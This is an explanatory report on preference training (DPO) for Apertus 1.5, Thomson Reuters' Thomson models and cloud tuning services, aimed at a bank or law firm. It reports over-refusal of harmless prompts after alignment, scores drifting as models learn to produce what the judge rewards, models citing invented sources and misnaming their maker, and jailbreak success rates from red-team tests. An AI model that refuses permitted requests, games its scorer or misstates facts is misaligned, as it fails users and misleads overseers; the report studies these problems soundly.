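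The bank also needs a separate result for each important rule. Suppose 40 of the 400 pairs concern customers in financial difficulty, and the scorer agrees with staff on 24 of them. That is 60%, but with so few pairs, guessing could produce the same result. The bank would have to collect more pairs on that rule or leave decisions about it to human reviewers.

A scorer's instructions can introduce a bias toward long answers. The helpfulness rubric for Apertus 1.5 includes an instruction to value concise answers, but it reserves its two highest marks for "extensive" and "in-depth" ones. The 70B model's average answer grew from 253 to 495 tokens over two rounds of DPO, the first on the fixed pairs and the second online, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4. The team wanted longer answers because reinforcement learning had made them too short, so the growth isn't evidence of bias by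 itself. But the bank can't tell from the higher score how much the answers improved apart from their length.

A simple test for length bias uses 100 pairs of answers that experts consider equally good, with one answer in each pair about twice as long as the other. An unbiased scorer would choose the longer answer about 50 times. A count above 60 would be hard to explain by chance.

The honesty rubric could cause a different problem. It gives 3 out of 5 to an answer that declines or admits not knowing, and 5 to a correct and confident answer. When a customer asks whether the bank will approve a mortgage, the bank's policy forbids the assistant to predict the result. A judge using this rubric might score a confident guess above a refusal, so the bank would have to rewrite the rubric before using it.

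Scores can also diverge from expert judgement as training continues, because the model learns to produce whatever scores highly. In version 1.5, the ratings for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following were so closely correlated (0.84 to 0.92) that the judge was close to measuring one overall impression of quality. This correlation justified using only the helpfulness score in online DPO, which takes less compute, but it also makes false answers that sound helpful hard to detect. On short factual questions, the 8B model gave false answers 71.5% of the time, compared with 71.9% for version 1.0, while the 70B model's rate rose from 54.0% to 59.6%. Other changes between the versions may have contributed, but higher preference scores did not bring better factual recall.

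To catch drift, the bank should have experts review a fresh sample of answers after every round of training and compare their verdicts with the scores. If 90% of the answers that score above 4.5 pass expert review in the first round but only 75% do in the fourth, a high score has become a less reliable sign that an answer will pass, even though the scorer hasn't changed. Experts can't detect this by reviewing old answers, because the model no longer writes them. The judge's scale may also be too coarse at the top, since 86.5% of the chosen answers for Apertus 1.5 scored between 4.9 and 5.0.

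With an open-weight scorer, the bank can keep the exact weights, and an auditor can rerun the scorer on the same answers years later.

### What the published files let an outsider check

The Apertus team publishes far more than most developers, and the files support different checks:

| Published item | What an outsider can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | The main sources of data, in the European Commission's format | Whether a particular text was included |
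| Code of Practice document | The stated policy on transparency and copyright | Whether the team followed it |
| List of datasets, with versions and licences | Whether a dataset was used and what its licence allows | Whether the original providers had the rights they claimed |
| Scored answers and preference pairs | Whether experts or another judge would choose the same answers | Which pairs caused a given behaviour |
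| Training code and settings | Whether the method matches the description | Whether a full rerun gives the same model |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | After which stage a behaviour appeared | What in that stage caused it |
| Charter and judge instructions | What the judge was told to reward | How consistently it did so |

The checkpoints are especially useful. A bank that finds the 8B model too cautious can download the versions saved after SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, put the same 200 customer questions to each, and start its own tuning from the one that suits it best. Repeating the original training is much harder because it took up to 4,096 graphics processors, according to *Apertus*, the peer-reviewed paper on version 1.0 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026).

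The team published the Code of Practice document voluntarily, and neither it nor the training summary states that the model meets a legal obligation. Schlag's slides go further and mark Apertus as compliant with Article 53, which contains the documentation duties for general-purpose models. The bank should rely on the documents rather than the slides. The documents cover only the model, so the bank would still have to prepare its own technical file for a credit assistant.

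Before each release, the team tests by hand whether the model could help with weapons, child abuse and other serious harms. It keeps the test criteria private because they could help attackers, and provides the review report only on request.

Openness can also lower test scores, because the team uses only training data with permissive licences. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied that rule to a standard SFT collection, the average score on 13 tests fell from 0.466 to 0.435. Almost all of the loss was on tests of general knowledge.

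### Safety results and known weaknesses

Apertus 1.5 is harder to misuse than its predecessor, but misusing it is still fairly easy. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 26.5% for the 8B model and from 31.9% to 29.1% for the 70B model. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model similar in size to the 8B model, had a rate of 1.6%, while Llama 3.3 70B had 39.2%. Direct requests succeeded against the Apertus 8B model only 1.3% of the time, but prompts that people had written to get around its rules succeeded 31.5% of the time.

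Xu and colleagues attribute the protection against misuse mainly to the model's limited abilities rather than to its alignment. Limited abilities may be reassuring about weapons, but they do not protect a bank, because a weak model can still promise a customer a mortgage.

The model also refuses many harmless requests. On a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly innocent, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after SFT to 81.5% after the alignment stages, and the 70B model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. DPO caused most of the increase. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. A bank customer who asks how criminals copy cards, in order to avoid it, could easily be refused an answer.

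The clearest improvement is in recognising things that don't exist. Asked about invented people or products, the 8B model declined to answer 87.1% of the time, up from 27.0%. That would help if a customer asked about an account type the bank has never offered. But the model now sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less common languages, which matters for a bank that must tell customers what they are talking to. The team found no such claims in its post-training data and suspects that the model learned this from text generated by other models.

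Reports from users fit the test results. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, describes how the digital agency Liip tested Apertus in a search tool for Zurich residents. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and more often indicated that it lacked information, but it still trailed commercial models in faithfulness, or how well the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not yet used it for a client. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, partly because its migration office handles sensitive papers in many languages. A Swiss bank would have better reason to try the model for translating letters than for explaining its lending policy.

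## DPO inside a legal publisher: Thomson Reuters' Thomson

The Apertus team trained its model from scratch, which few regulated companies can afford to do. Thomson Reuters took the more usual route and adapted somebody else's model. The company owns the Reuters news agency and Westlaw, a research database of court decisions and legislation. In August 2026 it launched Thomson, two language models for legal, tax and news work. In *Thomson*, the 121-page technical report, Chen, Parker and colleagues give the fullest public account so far of preference training inside a company, including the tests on which the model got worse during training. Most of these researchers work for Thomson Reuters, so their account of the method deserves more trust than their comparisons with competitors.

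Thomson-1.0-Large starts from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Thomson-1.0-Small from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

### The order of training

The large model went through six stages. The GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) follow from the processor counts and running times in the technical report:

| Stage | Training material | Running time | GPU-hours |
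|---|---|---|---|
| Value re-alignment | Preference pairs based on a public constitution | 4 hours | 210 |
| Continued pre-training | 200 billion tokens of text | 12 days | 36,300 |
| DPO stage 1 | Broad mix of preference pairs | 6 hours | 400 |
| DPO stage 2 | Pairs from research tasks | 9 hours | 600 |
| Reinforcement learning stage 1 | Single answers and single steps, scored | 3 days | 15,400 |
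| Reinforcement learning stage 2 | Whole research tasks, scored | 6 days | 35,100 |

The last two DPO stages together took about 1% of the total. Their timing matters more than their size because they had to teach the model to use the material it had just been trained on before the expensive reinforcement learning began.

Continued pre-training trains a finished model on more text, using the same next-token prediction as its original training. The team cut a pool of more than 19 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Roughly a third was company documents, a third rewritten versions of those documents, and a third general text to preserve the model's other skills. In one rewrite, a court opinion on prison transfers became a short lesson with questions and answers. According to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, the company has used less than 10% of its own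 content so far.

This stage damaged skills that Alibaba had added after its own pre-training, such as following instructions. The team repaired much of the damage by merging, or taking a weighted average of the parameters from before and after the stage. Training hard and then keeping only a modest share of the change worked better than training gently.

### A public constitution for a borrowed model

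A laboratory that Thomson Reuters runs jointly with Imperial College London re-aligned Qwen3.5-397B before legal knowledge was added, and named the result Snowdon. It did so because the original model scored 51.5 out of 100 on the team's test of political neutrality, and a news agency cannot easily use a model that presents one government's view of a dispute as fact.

The standard was the Public AI Constitution, which anyone may use and modify. Experts from several countries devised it to reflect universal values, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. The laboratory first edited the model's weights to weaken an internal pattern associated with the unwanted behaviour. It then reinforced the change with constitutional DPO, in which the chosen answer in every pair is the one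 that reflects the constitution.

Subject experts produced some of the pairs by questioning an early model on general topics, such as medicine and law, and on sensitive ones, where credible accounts differ or governments hold official positions. They made small corrections without changing the rest of the answer, but rewrote answers whose conclusion or framing was wrong. After a check against the constitution, the expert's version became the chosen answer and the model's original became the rejected one.

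An expert's small edits make good preference pairs, whereas a full rewrite also teaches the model the expert's style. Suppose an answer about a disputed border is accurate except for a sentence that treats one country's claim as settled. If the expert changes only that sentence, the original and edited answers have the same length, tone and structure, so the model has little to learn from them except how to treat the disputed claim.

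The remaining pairs were synthetic. Three open models were given the constitution and rewrote Qwen's answers, and an LLM judge discarded rewrites that were outdated or evasive or that refused to answer. The filter makes sense for a news agency, whose customers need to ask about contested subjects, but it means no synthetic pair has a refusal as its chosen answer.

Both model sizes gained about 75 points out of 100 on a separate test in which five LLM judges rated answers to geopolitical questions, while general ability stayed within a point of its starting value. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but a later test with a much larger set of attacks produced very different results.

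### Where the professional preference pairs came from

The team used DPO stage 1 to restore skills that the earlier stages had weakened and to teach the model to use its new knowledge. To restore skills, they took public prompts on mathematics, science, safety and other subjects, and had several open models answer each one. An LLM judge compared the answers in pairs and ranked them by number of wins. The best became the chosen answer. If the answer from the model in training ranked third or lower, it became the rejected answer; otherwise, the second best did.

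The judge always came from a different model family than the answering models, a precaution missing from Apertus 1.5. Using the runner-up as the rejected answer also teaches fine distinctions better than using the worst answer, as in Apertus 1.5.

For the second job, the company had decades of text by practising lawyers, which few other companies have. A model generated questions that could each be answered from a given document. Each question had to include all the necessary facts because the models answering it would not have access to the document. About a third of the questions required general reasoning over the whole document. Others changed a fact, tested a claim, required a calculation, or were written from the viewpoint of a judge, a lawyer or a layperson.

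Some answers came from other models and some from the model in training. For others, a critic model read the document and gave the model in training one hint at a time, such as a missing insight or a flaw to fix, but left it to write the reasoning itself. A judge with access to the document then picked the chosen and rejected answers, so it could reject a persuasive but subtly wrong answer that a judge relying on general knowledge might have preferred.

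The technical report illustrates another method with a court opinion about prosecutors who directed a police investigation. A language model turned the opinion into a map of facts, issues and legal rules. The task was to name the rules that decide whether the prosecutors have qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from some lawsuits. The chosen answer listed the three rules that the map linked to that issue or its facts. The rejected answer listed rules from the same opinion about who else could be sued, such as the county. The answers differed mainly in relevance, so their style offered few clues about which was preferred. However, any error in the map could make the pair wrong, and no lawyer checked the pairs individually.

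The team then ran an automated search for how much of each collection to use, mostly on the small model because that was cheaper. The mixture that worked best on the small model did worse on the large one than a mixture people had chosen by hand, and the search beat the hand-chosen mixture only after further runs on the large model. A bank that settles its data mix on a small model to save money should expect to adjust it at full size.

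### Pairs taken from the middle of a task

DPO stage 2 trained the large model for research tasks, in which it plans an investigation, searches databases, condenses long documents and writes a report with citations. The team recorded complete runs, cut them off at important decisions and had several models continue from the same point. The two runs in each preference pair are therefore identical up to that decision.

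One decision was whether to search at all. On a set of Reuters research questions, Qwen3.5-397B answered 81% of the time without using the search tools it had. The typical report written this way cited seven web addresses, all invented. After DPO stage 1, the share of answers written without searching had already fallen to 14%. A simple program could label the new pairs by choosing the continuation that called a search tool over the one that did not.

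Other pairs rewarded faithful summaries. One source document covered "McKenzie friends", lay helpers who assist people without a lawyer in court. The rejected summary stated that courts may let such helpers speak in "exceptional circumstances", a condition not in the document. The chosen summary said "certain circumstances". Such an error is easy to miss and could matter a great deal to a client. A judge scored each summary on how well the source supported its claims, and the team dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.

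The team had no reliable score for planning or for deciding what to search for next, so it labelled a stronger model's continuation as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected, without judging the individual pair. This is close to the design that made models abandon correct answers in the study by Blank and colleagues. The summary pairs were better mixed, but one model still wrote 61% of the chosen summaries and 11% of the rejected ones. This doesn't prove that Thomson learned an unwanted behaviour, but it does mean that a lawyer should challenge some of Thomson's correct answers to see whether it abandons them.

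### Getting experts to agree

Lawyers, like loan officers, disagree about what makes a good answer. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure for raising agreement among the experts whose labels they use to check LLM judges. The same procedure would work just as well for experts labeling preference pairs.

Staffing by legal specialty comes first, because a securities lawyer may be no better than a layperson on a fine point of family law. The project lead then drafts the instructions and checks them for known faults such as vague definitions, unclear scales and missing edge cases. An earlier analysis of instructions from language-research studies found at least one such fault in 77% of them.

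Next, the experts independently label five to ten deliberately difficult examples before comparing answers. A neutral expert settles any deadlock so that the more persistent arguer doesn't win by default. The team then revises the instructions and releases the full set, which the experts also label independently. Finally, they discuss only the examples on which they disagreed.

A small calculation shows why a raw percentage is not enough. Suppose two tax lawyers each compare 100 pairs of answers. Both prefer the first answer in 45 pairs and the second in 25, and they split over the other 30, half in each direction. They agree 70% of the time. But each lawyer picked the first answer 60 times, so two people choosing at random with the same habits would agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this element of chance:

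$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The project lead reads the 30 disputed pairs and finds that most compare a full answer without citations to a shorter one with them. The instructions did not cover that choice. With a new rule for it, the lawyers judge 100 new pairs and agree on 88. They both choose the first answer in 52 pairs and the second in 36. Chance agreement is now 51%, and kappa is 0.75.

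Kappa can also show that a high agreement rate is no better than chance. If each lawyer prefers the first answer in 95 of 100 pairs and they agree on 90, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. This can easily happen when nearly every pair contains one obviously bad answer.

A company should record its experts' agreement score from before the final discussion. After the experts have resolved every dispute, they agree on everything, so a later score doesn't show how clear the rule was. Chen and colleagues do not publish agreement scores for Thomson, so readers can judge the procedure but not how well it worked.

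### Why the loss divides by length

Standard DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer. A long answer has more tokens to add up, so its length affects the loss regardless of its quality. Legal answers vary from a sentence to several pages, and the team therefore used the average change per token:

$$\bar h(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

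where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar h(x,y_w) - \bar h(x,y_l)\big]\Big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w)$$

The last term rewards the model for imitating the chosen answer, and α sets how much that counts.

If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected answer of 100, the model has not learned to prefer either. Standard DPO sums these increases, giving 6 for the chosen answer and 2 for the rejected one, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. Averaging the increases over tokens gives 0.02 for both answers, so the loss correctly stays at 0.693.

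If the average is instead +0.02 for the chosen answer and −0.01 for the rejected one, the difference is 0.03. With β = 0.1, that difference would barely affect the loss, so length-normalised DPO needs much higher values of β. The team tried 5 and 10 for the constitutional stage. At 10, the loss in this example is 0.554, the same as in the bank's mortgage pair at β = 0.1. An auditor whose training record gives β without the exact formula could misjudge its effect by a factor of several hundred.

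Dividing by length doesn't correct the data. If reviewers nearly always choose the longer answer, the model can still learn to write long ones.

### Dropping SFT as a separate stage

Thomson has no SFT stage of its own. The team found that plain SFT quickly eroded general skills, even with a broad mix of examples, and that DPO eroded them much less. Qwen could already follow instructions, so SFT was not needed to get usable answers.

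The team still used imitation, but in a smaller role. The pre-training text already included instruction-style examples, and the α term in the loss adds more imitation where it is useful. The value of α is high for collections with one strictly correct answer or a fixed format, and low or zero for refusals, style and general helpfulness, where many answers would do. The term also counters the fall in the chosen answer's probability that Lambert describes.

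Before starting reinforcement learning, the team tested whether DPO had left the model able to learn well from it. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the model already produces occasionally, so DPO could be harmful if it eliminated the rare excellent answers, even if it raised the average.

Reward@k measures this as the expected best score among $k$ answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, reward@1 is their average, 0.5. Reward@2 is the average of the better score across the six possible pairs, 0.67. A model whose four answers each scored 0.55 would have a higher reward@1, but its reward@2 would also be 0.55.

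On prompts held back from DPO, the model scored higher after both stages than before them at every $k$ from 1 to 8, for summaries, everyday expert questions, citations and questions about the model's own identity. DPO had made good answers more common without making all answers alike. However, the test only compares two starting points for reinforcement learning. The team did not report a full reinforcement learning run without DPO, or one that started from SFT, so a reduction in later training is plausible but unmeasured.

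### Rewards for principles and citations

Reinforcement learning used 25 kinds of reward. The team screened those that relied on an LLM judge by checking that scores varied more between different answers than between repeated scorings of the same answer.

For the constitutional reward, experts collected contested issues from more than 100 countries. A model turned each issue and the constitution into a short policy, and people reviewed some of the policies. Testing software then produced questions designed to make a model break them. The policy on Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, forbids partisan advocacy, words such as "barbaric", and refusing merely because the subject is sensitive. One test question is a request for help arguing that the withdrawal proves Turkey is a barbaric country. To score well, a response has to engage with the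 subject without adopting the premise.

A bank could use the same method for its own rules. Its policy on credit decisions would forbid the model from predicting an outcome or refusing to explain how decisions are made.

The citation rewards check whether each source exists, whether the report repeats one source too often, whether the written citation and its link lead to the same document, whether the format is right, and whether the sources support the claims. The repetition score is the number of different sources divided by the sum of the square roots of each source's citation count. Occasional repetition lowers the score slightly, and heavy repetition lowers it more. For example, a report that cites one case four times and another once scores $2/(2+1) = 0.67$.

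For the last check, a judge breaks the report into separate claims and reads the cited documents. A supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.5, a claim without a citation 0.1, a claim with an irrelevant citation 0.05, and a claim that its source contradicts 0. Adding an irrelevant citation to an uncited claim therefore lowers the score. A report with six supported claims, two partly supported, one uncited and one contradicted averages 0.71.

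In the small model's first reinforcement learning stage, supported claims rose from about 47% to 65%, and uncited claims fell from 13% to 1%. The share of claims that contradicted their source, the error a lawyer would fear most, hardly changed.

### Safety fell, then partly recovered

The team published three safety results for the large model at three points in its development. The scores are percentages, and higher is better:

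| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon, after re-alignment | Thomson, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Re-alignment achieved its purpose but also made the model considerably easier to misuse. On an adversarial test of 11,167 attacks and trick questions, Qwen, the model Thomson Reuters downloaded, failed about 450. Snowdon failed about 2,360, and Thomson, the finished model, failed about 740. Thomson is much safer than Snowdon but still fails over 60% more often than Qwen.

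Robustness combines two legal tests. In one, the user tells the model to draft an argument based on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain the problem. In the other, the model should notice that a question lacks an essential fact, such as which state's law applies. Chen and colleagues also publish the missing-fact scores, which changed little (52.7, 51.1 and 57.9). If the robustness score is a plain average of the two, the overruled-case score must have dropped from about 81 to 33 before recovering to 63.

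The pairs suggest one explanation. Re-alignment trained the model to answer sensitive questions instead of avoiding them, and the synthetic pairs contained no refusals. Training a model to answer questions about elections may also make it more likely to draft a bad legal argument. This is a guess, because the published results don't separate the effects of the individual steps.

The team's own quick check had given little warning. It showed the drop of 0.8 points in refusals of unsafe requests, while the adversarial test, also run without the model's extended reasoning, showed a drop of 14.7 points. The quick check covered only plain refusals. The adversarial test also included disguised requests and questions that could lead the model to make things up, and Snowdon's scores fell most on invented or unreliable information. A bank that repeats a short refusal test after each stage could miss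 a similar problem.

Testing the small model wouldn't have revealed it either. After the same kind of re-alignment, the small model's adversarial score fell 1.5 points, from 89.2 to 87.7, compared with 17 points for the large model.

Snowdon scored much higher on political neutrality, but its pass rate on the political questions in the adversarial test fell from 97.8% to 72.4%. A refusal probably passes one test and is penalised in the other. The bank would need to decide which behaviour it wants before treating either number as a result.

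Five more training stages and a merge separate Snowdon from the finished model, and there are no adversarial scores for any point in between. Several of those stages included safety material, so outsiders can't tell which one repaired the damage. If the team had run the full test after each stage, it could have identified the one responsible and seen whether a later stage was undoing an earlier repair.

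The bank should therefore run the same broad test on the downloaded model and after every stage, with separate limits for continuing and for release. A 17-point drop might be acceptable halfway through if a later stage is meant to fix it, but it should block release if it remains at the end. The bank should compare the final score with the downloaded model's as well as the previous stage's.

The adversarial test relied heavily on one language model, GLM-5.2, which wrote most of the original questions and graded every answer. Nobody checked its grades against human judgement. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general safety certificate.

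### A blind study with unequal libraries

The team asked 35 attorney editors to compare Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The editors wrote 3,035 tasks of the kind they would bring to such a tool, about two thirds of them legal. For each task, they saw two answers side by side without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred Thomson in 53% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the other system, and the other system in 29% to 33%.

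Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news but not the open web, while the other systems could search the web but none of those databases. An earlier company comparison had a similar imbalance. In a post of 31 July, Thomson Reuters (2026) tested Thomson, using Westlaw, against competitors using web search on 53 legal questions, and LLM judges scored the answers. Comparisons like these can help a law firm choose a product, but they provide little evidence of what preference training contributed.

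The editors' detailed ratings narrow the advantage further. On legal questions, Thomson's answers were 5 to 10 points ahead for completeness and 6 to 9 for usefulness. For legal soundness, which a compliance department would care about most, they ranged from 1.2 points behind to 2.4 ahead. The editors liked Thomson's answers mainly because they covered more.

The team also compared the full system with versions of Thomson that had fewer or no tools. On legal questions, the version with only news search lost clearly to the full system, 24% to 57%, but the version with no tools lost only narrowly, 40% to 41%. If database access explained the preference for the full system, the version with no tools should have done worst. The instructions given to the model also differed between versions, and lawyers reading an answer may not check its citations, so the results are hard to interpret and too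 mixed to support a simple conclusion about the value of the databases.

Chen and colleagues tested the training more fairly by giving every model the same tools. On 53 legal research questions, Thomson scored 88.9, the Qwen model without that training 87.3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 90.8. Thomson's reports were more complete than Qwen's, but their citations supported slightly fewer of their claims. With so few questions, the gap between Thomson and Qwen could be due to chance.

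In its launch statement, Thomson Reuters claims that proprietary training and expert knowledge produce gains "that content access alone does not". The wider results offer some support for this. Thomson averaged 78.4 across ten groups of legal tests, compared with 73.3 for Qwen, and scored 85.7 on one set of practical legal tasks, compared with Qwen's 70.6. But these gains come from the whole pipeline, and the share due to DPO is unknown.

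### What it cost

The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, at roughly $5 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the two later DPO stages together cost about $5,000.

Total development cost about $40 million, covering staff, experts, outside partners and computing. Most of it went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* describes the sum as training costs over three months. According to the technical report, however, three months was the time from the first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to the finished models, and the spending covers a longer period. A bank that budgeted only for the final run would underestimate the total by a factor of almost 90 if it repeated all of Thomson Reuters' work, though it could do far less.

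The computing total also matters under the EU AI Act. Chen and colleagues use the European Commission's method to calculate a total of $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, well below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$. They do not compare this total with the threshold for modified models, which is one third of the original model's training compute.

Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. By the formula $6PD$, Thomson's training compute stays below one third of Qwen's if Alibaba trained Qwen on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens. It likely did, but a company in this position should get the figure or document an estimate. If it can do neither, the fallback threshold is $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and Thomson used about 14 times that. The two later DPO stages used $5.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which alone would be well below the threshold. Continued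 pre-training and reinforcement learning are therefore more likely than DPO to make a company that tunes a model its legal provider.

### What an auditor could check

| Subject | Public record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name and version | Alibaba's training data |
| Principles | Full constitution | Results for each clause |
| Preference pairs | Sources, methods and a few examples | Number of pairs, agreement scores, the pairs themselves |
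| DPO settings | Loss formula, values of β tried for re-alignment | β and learning rate for the two later stages |
| Computing | Processors, hours and operations for each stage | Measured efficiency for the large model, which the team estimated from the small one |
| Safety | Make-up of the adversarial test, scores at three points | Adversarial scores for the stages in between |
| Model | Weights of the small model | Weights of the large model |

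Outsiders can test some claims on the small model, though its licence covers only academic and non-commercial use. Its model card, Thomson Reuters' *Thomson 1.0 Small*, repeats the training compute and the order of the stages. The small model skipped DPO stage 2, so it only approximates the large model that customers use.

Thomson Reuters keeps the most useful records internally. A central catalogue lists every dataset and saved model under a permanent identifier, with the job that produced it and each job that later used it. Staff can trace a finished model back to its datasets, processing steps and earlier training runs. For synthetic examples, the pipeline also keeps the source text, the reasoning and the reference answer. If a Westlaw editor found an error in a practice note, the company could look up which training examples came from that note.

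Customers need such records for each version because the base model keeps changing. In a 24 August post, Thomson Reuters (2026) names Snowdon as the current base and says it has replaced the underlying model many times. The company's press release describes the base only as a strong open-source foundation, as The Next Web noted. A law firm whose clients restrict the use of Chinese technology would have to read the technical report to learn that the model began as Qwen.

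Chen and colleagues call alignment with the constitution an aspiration and "make no claim of complete or guaranteed adherence". A customer can therefore hold Thomson Reuters to having trained on the constitution, but not to every answer complying with it. A law firm that needs a firmer promise, such as that Thomson will not draft arguments from overruled cases, would have to write it into the contract with a test and a pass mark, and rerun the test whenever the model changes.

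## DPO as a hosted service: OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Thomson Reuters holds the weights of its models, so it can decide how long to keep each version. A company that tunes through a cloud provider uploads a file of preference pairs and receives the name of a model it can call. It needs no GPUs, but it usually depends on the provider to keep the model running. That dependence is a serious drawback in December 2026, because OpenAI is closing its DPO service and Microsoft accepts only existing customers. Of the three providers, only Amazon is open to new customers.

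### Who can still start a DPO job

OpenAI is closing its service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never tuned a model. On 2 July it cut off those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

OpenAI is also retiring the models for which it offers DPO, listed in its guide *Direct preference optimization* as GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The shutdown date for nano and all its customer-tuned versions was 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the other two, and OpenAI retires tuned versions together with their base models. A bank that tuned one of these two models on 5 January, the last possible day, could use it for nine days. OpenAI recommended replacing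 tuned nano models with GPT-5.4 nano, which is not on its DPO list and which it will withdraw on 1 April.

Microsoft offers DPO in Foundry, its AI platform, for GPT-4o and the three GPT-4.1 models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also lists open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B, but only for SFT. The GPT base models reached their retirement dates in October, but existing customers can train on them until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. Microsoft's lifecycle policy identifies existing customers by subscription, the unit that holds a customer's cloud resources, so a bank that opens a new subscription for a project might not qualify.

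Amazon's service is part of SageMaker AI, a platform run by its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Model customization* lists 38 open-weight models that customers can tune, from developers including Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most of them support DPO, but a bank should check that its chosen model does before collecting preference pairs. AWS offered DPO for Gemma 4 when it added the model in June, but its *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Qwen3.5 models* (2026) mentions only SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning. Amazon also offers DPO on its own Nova models, on different terms.

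### From a file of pairs to a tuned model

All three services take a text file with one preference pair per line. In OpenAI's format, each line contains the conversation, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. Microsoft uses the same fields (Microsoft, 2026), so a bank can use the same file with both. Amazon calls the two outputs "chosen" and "rejected".

OpenAI's DPO service trains only on one-turn conversations. This makes it awkward to teach an assistant to keep a correct answer when a customer objects, because the objection comes in a second turn. Amazon's DPO format for Nova allows earlier turns before the preference pair.

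None of these formats has a field for the reviewer, the rule, or which model wrote each answer. The bank has to keep that information in its own dataset record and link it to each line with a hash.

DPO needs a modest amount of data. AWS recommends at least 1,000 pairs for Nova, and OpenAI suggests thousands to tens of thousands. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) demonstrates the process with 500 invented pairs for a cheerful customer-service assistant, using 400 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The code generates the prompts from ten starting questions and splits them without shuffling, so 49 of the 50 test prompts come from a single question about faster shipping. A bank that adapted this code could end up testing its mortgage assistant almost entirely on one topic, such as card fees.

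OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers first and starting DPO from the resulting model. Microsoft and Amazon also allow this order. The two steps produce two jobs and two models, and the record has to identify both jobs and both models.

The range for β differs between services:

| Service | Permitted β | Value in the provider's example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 to 2, or "auto" | 0.1 |
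| Microsoft | Not set in the walkthrough | None |
| Amazon, open-weight models | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Amazon Nova | 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.1 |

These differences in β have a large effect on the loss. In the earlier mortgage example, the two log-ratios differed by 3. With β = 1, which OpenAI calls a sensible starting point, the loss for that pair is 0.049, and the model has little left to learn from it. With β = 0.01, the loss is 0.678, barely below its starting value of 0.693. A bank that used β = 1 at OpenAI cannot repeat its run on Amazon's open-weight models because Amazon limits β to 0.1 for them.

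The setting's name can also mislead. AWS's *DPO* calls it `adam_beta`, but it is unrelated to the two settings called betas in Adam, a common training algorithm. OpenAI's default is "auto", which lets the platform choose the value, so a bank that wants a complete record should enter a number.

Amazon truncates any example longer than the maximum the customer has set. If the limit is 2,048 tokens and a credit file takes up 4,000, the model can't train on the whole file together with the answer. The job may still finish normally, so long documents need a separate length check.

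### Adapters, seeds and checkpoints

Microsoft tunes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and Amazon offers a choice between LoRA and updating every parameter. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For one matrix $W$ of the model, the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their rank and α is a scaling factor (unrelated to the α in Thomson's loss). If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The trained addition, called an adapter, is therefore cheap to store but useless without the exact base model. A customer who has saved an adapter should save the base model too, or have Amazon merge the two.

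A seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Amazon requires one. Microsoft picks one at random if the customer doesn't, and warns that two jobs with the same seed and settings can occasionally produce different results.

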